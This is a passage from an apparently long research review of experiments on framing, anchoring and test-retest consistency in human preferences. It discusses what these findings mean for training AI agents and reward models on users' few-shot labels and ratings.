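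Their figures show which programme they would have favoured. The programme that saved more lives cost $55 million. Someone who thought it would be only as good as its rival if it cost $40 million, for example, should prefer the rival when it costs $55 million. By this measure, only 4 percent favoured the programme that saved more lives. People choosing between the programmes can give "it saves more lives" as a good reason without deciding how much money a life is worth, but they have to decide that when they fill in the missing figure.

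**Query theory**, proposed by Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan, explains preferences by the order in which reasons come to mind. People value an option by asking themselves a series of questions, such as why they might want it and why they might not. They think of more reasons for the first question than for later ones, partly because recalling some reasons makes others harder to remember. Johnson and colleagues used this to explain why people demand more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Sellers think first about the advantages of owning it, while buyers think first about the disadvantages. When researchers told people to consider the questions in the opposite order, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared.

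If these mechanisms apply to the Ultimatum Game, the user's cut-off could depend on how she expresses it. If fairness matters most to her, she may give it more weight when she accepts or rejects whole offers. She may give money more weight when she names the smallest sum she would accept, because that answer is in dollars. Her labels might then imply a cut-off of $3.50 even if she would name $2.50 when asked. Asking her to explain why a rejection was desirable could also make her think first of reasons to reject. None of these experiments tested the Ultimatum Game, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

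### Changing the description or the comparison

People's answers can also change when the task stays the same and only the description differs. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between these programmes:

- 200 people will be saved.
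- There is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

Here 72 percent chose the certain outcome. Another group of 155 saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain outcome.

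Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600, but 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

Each student read only one version, so the experiment can't show which students would have answered differently had they read the other. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same shift among university faculty and physicians.

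One might object that the two descriptions aren't quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" leaves the deaths of the other 400 implicit. A reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer it, and may have a stable preference despite misunderstanding the options.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids the problem of ambiguous wording. They asked 150 people to make two decisions, after looking at both:

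| Decision | Certain option | Gamble | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Win $240 | 25% chance to win $1,000 | Certain option (84%) |
| Losses | Lose $750 | 75% chance to lose $1,000 | Gamble (87%) |

The two majority choices, which 73 percent of people picked as a pair, combine to give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options combine to give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3 percent chose that pair. When another 86 people saw the combined gambles written out, all of them chose the better one.

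A user who labels examples one at a time could run into the same problem. Each label might seem right on its own, while together they describe a policy she would reject if she saw it written out. Her labels would then be a poor guide to what she wants, even though she chose each one deliberately.

Answers also depend on whether people see options separately or side by side. Christopher Hsee, George Loewenstein and others explain this by *evaluability*, which is how easily someone can judge an attribute without anything to compare it with. In one of their examples, described in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more highly, while people who saw both preferred the second.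 Without a comparison, it is easy to disapprove of drunk driving but hard to know whether 5,000 jobs is a lot.

The same thing happens with prices. In one study that Ariely and colleagues cite, one group of people would pay about as much to clean up a single polluted lake in Ontario as another group would pay to clean up all the polluted lakes there. In another study, people priced small and large quantities of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The gap between the two prices was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced each.

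This affects how examples should be collected. Kwon and colleagues' users labelled negotiations "yes" or "no" one at a time, while most personalised reward models learn from pairs of answers. Someone judging a single negotiation might mark it down for a rude message and overlook the excellent deal the agent won. She might prefer the same negotiation if she saw it next to a politer one with a worse deal. Neither format is always right, because comparison gives her useful information but can exaggerate small differences she would never notice in an agent she used every day.

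### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely and colleagues designed their experiments to show that people's answers can fit together even when they had no preference to begin with. If so, a sceptic who accepts all these effects can't treat consistent answers as proof of an existing preference.

They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, which are essentially random, and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. Then they stated the most they would pay. The stakes were real, because a random draw could require students to buy a product on the basis of their answers. The researchers divided the students into five groups according to their two digits. These are the average prices for the groups with the lowest, middle and highest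 numbers:

| Product | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $13.45 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $29.27 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $12.55 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $18.09 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. A number that influences a later judgement is called an *anchor*. Yet more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary price levels and sensible rankings *coherent arbitrariness*.

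They suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her number is 25, she is asked about a price that falls inside both ranges, so her values don't settle the answer. If she happens to say yes to the average wine, she then has to say yes to the rare wine, since it is better, and both of her prices must be at least $25. Her first answer was arbitrary, but it sets the level of her later answers, and she keeps them in a consistent order because she knows which wine is better.

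To rule out ignorance of the product, the researchers next used something that people could fully experience before pricing it. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise and asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were much the same. In effect,

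price(x) ≈ a × v(x),

where v(x) rises with the length of the noise in much the same way for everyone, and a depends on the first price that a person considered. Someone who looked only at how prices changed with length would see tidy behaviour that seemed to come from a stable preference. The arbitrary part, a, would show up only when people who had started from different anchors were compared.

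The order of the questions mattered too. In a version with longer noises and ten times the stakes, people wanted $5.56 on average to hear a 300-second noise if they had just priced a shorter one, but only $3.65 if they had just priced a longer one. They seem to have priced the first noise fairly close to its anchor, whatever its length, and then adjusted up or down for the next. In another experiment, people priced three different noises, each with a different anchor, and the first anchor still influenced their final price more than the most recent one did.

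However, the anchor had no detectable effect on how people in the high-stakes version ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering spoiled milk. So people may have had a settled view of how annoying the noise was, but not of what that annoyance was worth in dollars. But anchors did affect some choices that didn't involve money. When people traded the noise against drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar, those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those first asked about three minutes.

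The Ultimatum user's cut-off resembles a price more than a ranking. Almost everyone agrees that an offer of $4 is better than an offer of $2, so she will probably reject offers below some amount and accept those above it. If the first split she saw pulled that amount up to $4, her remaining labels could all fit a $4 cut-off. A language model could learn the cut-off and predict her next 20 labels perfectly, which would show that she was applying a rule, but not that she had the rule before she started labelling. Ariely and colleagues make the same point about the economic theory that treats consistent choices as evidence of true preferences. A person who remembers her past choices and tries to stay in line with them will look consistent even if the first choice was arbitrary.

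### How well anchoring holds up

How often this happens depends on how strong anchoring is, and later studies have often found weaker effects on what people will pay. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated Ariely and colleagues' procedure with common goods and found only very weak effects. They found none with lotteries.

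Maniadis, Tufano and List then revisited the original work and also found a smaller effect. The Nottingham School of Economics, where Tufano worked on the study, concluded that it was too soon for a radical revision of economic models. On the research blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) disagreed with how Maniadis and colleagues had read their own data. They argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones and weren't a failed replication. An estimate can be smaller than the original and still be too imprecise to contradict it.

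Anchors reliably influence answers to factual questions, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but studies of whether they influence what people would pay for products have had inconsistent results (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019, *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*).

The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, is a meta-analysis that combines 2,601 effect sizes. In the 1,280 comparisons between high and low anchors, the average effect was 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the high anchor would give a higher answer than a random person who saw the low one about 72 percent of the time. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But the results varied greatly between studies, and effects were smaller or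 absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to answer well.

Ariely and colleagues' product experiment had both of these features, so its threefold price differences are probably not typical. The meta-analysis is still worrying for few-shot specifications, because their examples don't look random. A user who sees a list of sample splits may reasonably assume that the designers chose typical ones. Her reaction to the first few could then be partly a sensible response to information, which makes it harder to tell whether the examples distorted her preference or informed it.

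Even a weak anchoring effect shows that orderly answers can have an arbitrary starting point. But if anchors usually move a cut-off by only a few cents, most users needn't worry about the effect.

### Familiar choices and new ones

People who know a subject well should have less need to construct a preference, and some evidence supports this. In *It's education, not gender*, Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017) showed people an irrelevant number, or anchor, and then asked how much they would need to be paid for a work task. The anchor had a stronger influence on those with less education and less work experience. Someone who has been paid for many jobs presumably has a better idea of what her time is worth, although education may also help people ignore an irrelevant number.

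People can be familiar with a product without having a settled idea of what they would pay for it. The business students had surely drunk wine and eaten chocolate before, but they had probably had little practice working out the most they would pay for a particular bottle. Repetition alone didn't remove the anchor's effect either. In the noise experiment, people named nine prices and often heard the noise again in between, but the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups showed no sign of narrowing.

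Ariely and colleagues also had people bid against each other in small auctions for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. Bids within each auction moved closer together over the rounds, but the level they moved towards depended on the anchor. People given a one-dollar anchor earned an average of 59 cents per noise, while those given a ten-cent anchor earned 8 cents. Someone who saw only one auction might have concluded that the bidders were discovering the true price of the noise.

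This makes it harder to interpret the markets in which preference reversals eventually disappeared. Those results fit the discovered preference hypothesis. But people who lose money whenever their answers conflict also have a reason to make them agree, and they can do that by changing either answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to start people from different anchors and see whether they ended up with the same preferences.

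The experiments suggest that people are most consistent when one option is clearly better than another of the same kind, such as a rare wine and an average one. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise expect preferences to be stable where one AI answer is plainly better than another, and to be constructed more where the question is ambiguous or involves contested values. People are least consistent when they have to trade one thing against another, such as money against risk, lives or annoyance. The Ultimatum user's cut-off is such a trade-off, between money and fairness. She may always have rejected insulting offers without having had to decide whether $2.80 out of $10 is insulting.

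## Whether users give the same answer again, later or in another format

A simple way to find out whether a user's labels reflect a lasting preference is to ask her the same questions again. Retest agreement is the share of questions she answers the same way both times. On yes-or-no questions, agreement near 50 percent usually means that a language model can learn almost nothing from her labels about what she wants. Agreement near 100 percent is stronger evidence of a lasting preference.

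### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history. For each question, they compared two answers from the same model, one written with access to memories about them and one without. They could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same.

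Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons:

| First judgement | Same answer preferred on the repeat | Implied chance that one label is right | Implied chance that three labels are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% | 61% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% | 35% |
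| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% | 51% |

The last two columns assume that the random-utility model is correct. Suppose that a person has a fixed preference on each question and picks the option she really prefers with probability p, whatever she answered before. She agrees with herself if she is right both times or wrong both times, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8. The chance that three labels are all correct is then 0.8³, or 51 percent. A user who labels three negotiations, as Kwon and colleagues' participants did, would have about an even chance of getting at least one wrong. With ten labels, the chance that all are correct falls to 11 percent.

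People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, as the random-utility model predicts. The team therefore tested its reward model only on pairs where participants had found one answer much better. An agent trained only on such pairs will still have to handle cases where the user's preference is slight.

These figures are rough. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent, which puts the chance of three correct labels between about one-third and two-thirds. Some of the 24 mismatches may not be full reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" on the repeat, and the team counted that as a disagreement. But participants weren't choosing between near-identical answers, because a language model had screened 100 candidate pairs for each person and the team kept the 15 with the largest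 differences that came from the memories.

### When errors are not independent

We can't tell from an agreement rate of 68 percent how many preferences people have. They could have a preference on every question and express it correctly 80 percent of the time. They could also have firm preferences on 36 percent of the questions and answer the rest at random. Half of the random answers would match by chance, so agreement would again be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Asking more often would recover the preferences in the first case. In the second, the formula's "right" answer doesn't exist for most questions, so asking more often can't recover it.

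Constructed preferences also make a person's errors depend on one another. The Ultimatum Game user, for example, might think mainly about fairness on 80 percent of days and mainly about money on the others. She would reject three middling offers on a fairness day and accept all three on a money day. If a researcher asks again on another day, she will give the same labels 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which matches the retest agreement of someone who errs independently on 20 percent of labels. But because her labels all change together, collecting 20 in one sitting would not help, while collecting a few on several different days would. It's also unclear whether fairness is her true preference just because she thinks about it more often.

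Anchors and a wish to stay consistent can raise agreement instead. A retest with the same list can't rule out either explanation, so a good test has to vary the questions as well as the day.

### Moral judgements over several sessions

A larger study did vary how it presented the questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 pairs, counting repeats, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. There were five sessions, about two days apart, and the results cover 404 people who completed at least three.

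On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. By the earlier formula, two answers to the same question would agree about 89 percent of the time for the most stable pair and 68 percent for the least stable. People were therefore about as consistent on the hardest kidney decisions as the ten chatbot users were overall, and much more consistent on the easiest.

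These figures slightly overstate the participants' consistency, because a person's "usual" answer is the one she gave most often. Someone who saw a pair six times and chose by coin toss each time would still give her usual answer about 66 percent of the time on average. The 80 percent for the least stable pair is therefore closer to chance than it first appears.

The study is still good evidence of stability, because the researchers shuffled the eight facts and randomly swapped the patients' positions each time a pair appeared. A participant who relied on the first fact she read, or favoured the patient on the left, would often have contradicted herself. Most participants hadn't allocated kidneys before, so they may have worked out their answers during the study, but they usually gave the same answer when a pair was repeated.

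Keswani and colleagues used each participant's answers to other pairs of patients to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. Participants changed their answers more often when the weighted facts favoured one patient only slightly. People with a fixed preference who make errors would behave this way, but so would people who are torn between two considerations and go with whichever comes to mind.

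Some people's preferences also seemed to change. The researchers trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. Errors alone would make these models differ, but the differences also grew with the time between sessions, though only weakly (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer facts, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired.

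The researchers also split participants at the median for consistency of answers and for consistency of models. The 153 people in the less consistent half on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. Models trained on their choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the choices of the 147 people in the more consistent half on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the less consistent group also got worse the further a session was from the one used for training. An agent trained once on such a person's labels would gradually stop representing her preferences, even if every label was accurate when she gave it.

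The participants may have been more careful than most, since 1,227 people passed the attention checks but only 404 completed three sessions. The study was also short, with even those who finished all five sessions taking a little over eight days on average, while an agent might act for a user for months. For longer periods, Ghafouri and colleagues cite much less encouraging evidence. In Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Those questions were more abstract than a choice between two described patients, and many respondents may never have thought about them.

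### Conflicting ratings in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues think that the ratings used to train language models often have the same problem, and they looked for it in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots and rated the answers with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a score from 1 to 100, which people didn't see. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

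Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given conflicting ratings to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these into four categories:

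| Category | Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" (10, 50 and 100) |
| Constructed preference | The person judges by whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model (87 and 54) |
| Measurement artifact | The person is confused or inattentive | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt (47 and 1) |
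| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that is still forming | 1 | Agreement that leading an insurrection makes someone a bad person (63 and 85) |

The 57 percent figure for non-attitudes covers only these 44 cases, which the researchers picked because the ratings conflicted. They left out people who had given the same answer similar ratings twice, so, as they acknowledge, they can't estimate how common each category is among ratings in general. They also assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes.

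The "Hello" ratings may have a simpler explanation. She may have consistently thought the reply was fine but been unsure whether a fine greeting deserves 50, because it is nothing special, or 100, because nothing is wrong with it. The 10 is harder to explain, but she may have been careless with the slider. If the researchers had asked whether the reply was acceptable, she might have said yes every time. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so she probably gave all three ratings within about an hour, which leaves little time for a real change of mind.

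The overall rates are also misleading, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involve identical answers. In the other 71, people rated different answers, almost always to the same prompt, and may simply have liked one more than the other.

The same problem probably affects the more dramatic finding that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56 percent of her similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a larger count in the appendix, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs are inconsistent. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to each opening prompt, which would produce as many as 48,000 pairs across the dataset's 8,011 conversations. Most of the "inconsistencies" may therefore be participants preferring one chatbot's answer to another's, which the ratings were meant to record.

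Nobody in PluriHarms had rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered their similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. This produced only seven pairs of requests, and in their own analysis they treat four of these as different in substance. In one pair, the first request is about how a school records and shares grades, and the second is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Such pairs are expected because Li, Mire and colleagues created the PluriHarms requests by having a language model rewrite the same prompts at 11 levels of harm. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", the person gave a clearly higher rating to the request that Ghafouri and colleagues considered more harmful.

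The three pairs judged equivalent are a fairer test. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. Gaps that large occurred 5 percent of the time for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 24 percent of the time for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

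Small differences in wording might justify some of the gaps between a person's ratings of similar requests. For example, one reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdowns. That explanation works less well for two questions about finding security flaws in an app. Their average ratings were almost the same (48 and 49), yet 22 percent of people rated them more than 30 points apart. If one wording had sounded worse to most people, the averages would have differed more.

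Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. They measure consistency here without a retest, by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if she had rated a random selection of prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy violations from severe ones can therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all alike. The less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, but this doesn't show that their views were unstable.

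The size of the effect is uncertain too. Li, Mire and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. If they used all 150 prompts, 17 is 11 percent. The two figures add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, which may be where the published number comes from. They had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, for which almost any change of panel could alter the verdict. Measuring how much consistency matters would require comparing these results with panels drawn from a random half of the raters.

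### Ratings, choices and general principles

The preference reversals between choosing and pricing bets suggest that changing the format of a question can matter as much as asking it on another day. An early study of chatbot answers seemed to find the same thing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human judgements of 500 pairs of answers in two formats. In one, people rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw both answers and chose the better one or called it a tie. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format and checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one people chose:

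| | Choice: tie | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal ratings** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Answer 1 rated higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Answer 2 rated higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for about 59 percent of the pairs. In about three-quarters of those cases, one format produced a tie and the other didn't. Ties are common when people rate answers in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and like most of them. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5 percent of the pairs, but the winners still differed in about a third of these.

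The results also can't show that anyone changed their mind, because different people used each format. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ratings and rankings as coming from the same annotators, but the appendix to the 2023 study lists 13 people for each format.

People disagreed about as much when they used the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1 percent agreement between ratings and choices. The format may still have had some effect, since two groups of three should agree more closely than one person and a group. But much of the apparent inconsistency could be disagreement between people.

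The format did affect which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings of answers and another on its choices between answers. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers to each new question, and people judged its picks against answers from a stronger model. When people chose between answers, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on choices gained 4.3 points and the model trained on ratings gained 5. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which kind of feedback works better, depending on whether people chose between answers or rated them.

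Zhao and colleagues had fifteen experts on Chinese painting rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compare the paintings in pairs after two days' rest. All five experts on a type of painting agreed on 42 percent of pairs when they chose directly, but on only 29 percent when the researchers worked out their choices from their ratings. This is probably because experts can agree that one painting is better than another without agreeing on what deserves a 4.

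The experts were also consistent with themselves. Each judged 30 pairs twice, with at least ten others in between, and gave the same answer 78 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the expert. Memory may have helped, but they also had years of training and a written description of what each score meant, and most users labelling examples for an agent have neither.

This suggests that comparisons may give more repeatable labels than scores in a few-shot specification. But comparisons don't show whether either option is good enough. The Ultimatum Game user can easily say that $2.80 is a better offer than $2.60, but the agent needs to know whether to accept $2.80.

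Users can also state general principles instead of judging examples. Before talking to the chatbots, PRISM participants rated how important it was for an AI system to be factual, creative and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of the best answer. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings, and suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design might be responsible. Someone who values creativity in general may not want it in an answer about visas, so a mismatch doesn't prove that her stated principles are meaningless. But if she gives an agent both a principle and a few examples, they may conflict.

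### Scoring a model against the user's own consistency

Retest agreement is also a fairer standard for judging a model of someone's preferences. Dividing the model's accuracy by retest agreement gives a score of 1 when the model predicts a person's answers as well as her earlier answers do.

In the chatbot-memory study, a reward model correctly predicted 72.8 percent of participants' strong preferences, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model that judged the answers directly. Participants repeated their own strong preferences 73.9 percent of the time, and dividing the reward model's accuracy by that rate gives a score of 0.985. The reward model had not seen any choices by the people it was tested on, which suggests that much of what was predictable about their choices came from tastes they shared with others.

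A model with a score near 1 may still have room to improve. Retest agreement compares two of a person's answers, either of which may be wrong, whereas a perfect model would always predict their true preference. If the person's errors are independent, 73.9 percent retest agreement implies that a perfect model could predict 85 percent of their answers, so the reward model was about 12 points short. But with only 46 repeated strong preferences, true retest agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 87 percent, so both the score and the gap are imprecise.

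Dividing a model's accuracy by retest agreement also makes the model look better when people are less consistent. Participants repeated their slight preferences only 58.6 percent of the time, so a model that predicted those preferences correctly 58.6 percent of the time would get a perfect score. That could mean the model had fully learned a weak preference, or that there was hardly any preference to learn.

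## Whether examples and requested explanations change what users say they want

A user who writes a few-shot specification has to study and label examples, and often has to explain her labels. Any of these steps could change what she says she wants. Retests can miss such a change because a user who changes her mind while labelling may then give the new answer every time.

### Grading outputs changes people's standards

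Developers who build products on language models have a task similar to the Ultimatum Game user's. They need automatic checks that separate good outputs from bad ones the way they would themselves. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool for this called EvalGen, described in *Who Validates the Validators?*. The tool suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and she marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that best match her marks.

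Nine developers tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, a language model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, with instructions not to extract hashtags. Five of the nine changed their standards while grading. They wanted new criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones.

Hashtags caused one of these changes. A developer noticed that some outputs kept the # in hashtags, such as "#justdoit", while others dropped it, listing "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". The developer wasn't sure whether dropping it was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Of two other developers, one didn't want Nike in the list at all, and the other wanted it there without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the # character and so matched only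 the grades of the developer who wanted Nike listed.

Two developers first required every item the model listed to be a proper noun, and marked an output as bad if even one item wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to relax the rule to require only that most items be proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to do some grading to work out what those criteria are. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging any outputs, and they compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more student work.

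### Discovering a standard or creating one

Criteria drift could mean that examples help people discover what they want. The hashtag case fits this reading well. "No hashtags" leaves open what to do about "Nike", and the developers may not have thought about it until they saw it in an output. If the outputs alone had determined their standards, the two developers with firm views should have agreed. Their disagreement suggests that each relied on something they brought to the task, such as an idea of what the list was for.

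The proper-noun case is harder to explain as discovery. The original rule was clear and already covered the outputs that broke it. The developers relaxed it after seeing what the model tended to produce, so they might have kept the stricter rule with a better model.

Whether this counts as creating a want depends on whether the developers would call the model's performance irrelevant. Someone who has to use the model's current outputs may sensibly accept imperfect ones. But a relaxed standard is a poor basis for training, because an agent can improve beyond its current outputs. If an output gets full reward when most of its items are proper nouns, the agent earns no extra reward for getting all of them right.

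One developer also twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, just to be consistent with earlier marks. In the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, an arbitrary first price could set the level of a person's later ones, but this developer knowingly let earlier marks override a present judgement. The resulting marks would be consistent, so a language model could not learn from them which ones the developer disagreed with.

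Shankar and colleagues doubt that the developers' criteria would have settled after another hour or two of grading, because the developers were adapting them to the particular outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. Their study was too short to test this, and only three of the nine developers went back for a second round. A more direct test would give two similar groups of developers outputs from a better and a worse model, and see whether the groups end up with different standards.

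Two later studies found similar behaviour. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2026), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs. The participants wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers to three requests in their area, such as a request for breakfast advice. For each request, they wrote criteria once after reading only the request, and again after reading three answers to it.

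The experts could state many of their criteria before they saw an answer. One dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend only cereals with less than 20 percent of the recommended daily limit for added sugar. After reading the answers, however, experts, ordinary users, and language models given the same task all wrote criteria about features of those answers, so their criteria became more alike.

Everyone in each area had read the same three answers, so the answers probably supplied some of the criteria. Participants may still have been discovering what they already wanted, because an answer can remind a dietitian of something she would have listed with more time. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed some participants to read different answers and others to spend the extra time without reading any. The sugar limit is better evidence of a standard that existed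 beforehand, although it may be professional knowledge more than personal preference.

In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Chen and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 practitioners refine a language model's scores for things like essays and job applications. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually. The researchers then built Attune, which compares the items itself and proposes criteria to the user. Eight experts in fields such as medicine, law and education tried it. They quickly accepted most of the proposed criteria and added and deleted a few. After that, they rarely changed the list but kept using it to see why items had received their scores.

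The experts may have recognised their own standards, or they may have adopted reasonable ones that someone else had written. Some tested the list by adding a criterion of their own, and when no item met it, they took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete. But a lawyer may care about a clause that none of today's leases contains, and an agent trained on the list could later encounter a lease that includes it. Chopra and colleagues could have shown similar experts different lists to see whether the experts crossed out criteria that didn't fit or accepted whatever they were given.

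### Changing the answers while the goal stays fixed

Something can change how a person labels examples without changing what she wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught all their participants the same goal and then tried to change how they expressed it. Participants learned a game in which a van drives across a grid. Each move subtracts a point, each coin adds a point, and reaching the destination adds 50. They then compared pairs of short paths that the van might take.

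Two natural ways to compare paths are by *partial return*, the points the van earns on the path itself, and by *regret*, the points the path gives up compared with the best possible decisions. Suppose one van moves a step away from its destination to pick up a coin, while another moves a step towards the destination. The first has scored 0 so far and the second −1, so the first has the higher partial return. But the first van now needs an extra move to get back to where it started, so it will probably finish with fewer points. Two people who both want the highest final score could label this pair in opposite ways.

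The researchers tried to steer some people towards each rule and compared their choices with those of a control group. The table shows how often people's choices agreed with the rule in question:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Agreement with partial return: control group | Agreement with partial return: steered group | Agreement with regret: control group | Agreement with regret: steered group |
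|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people to use one rule | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then tested them on a different game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

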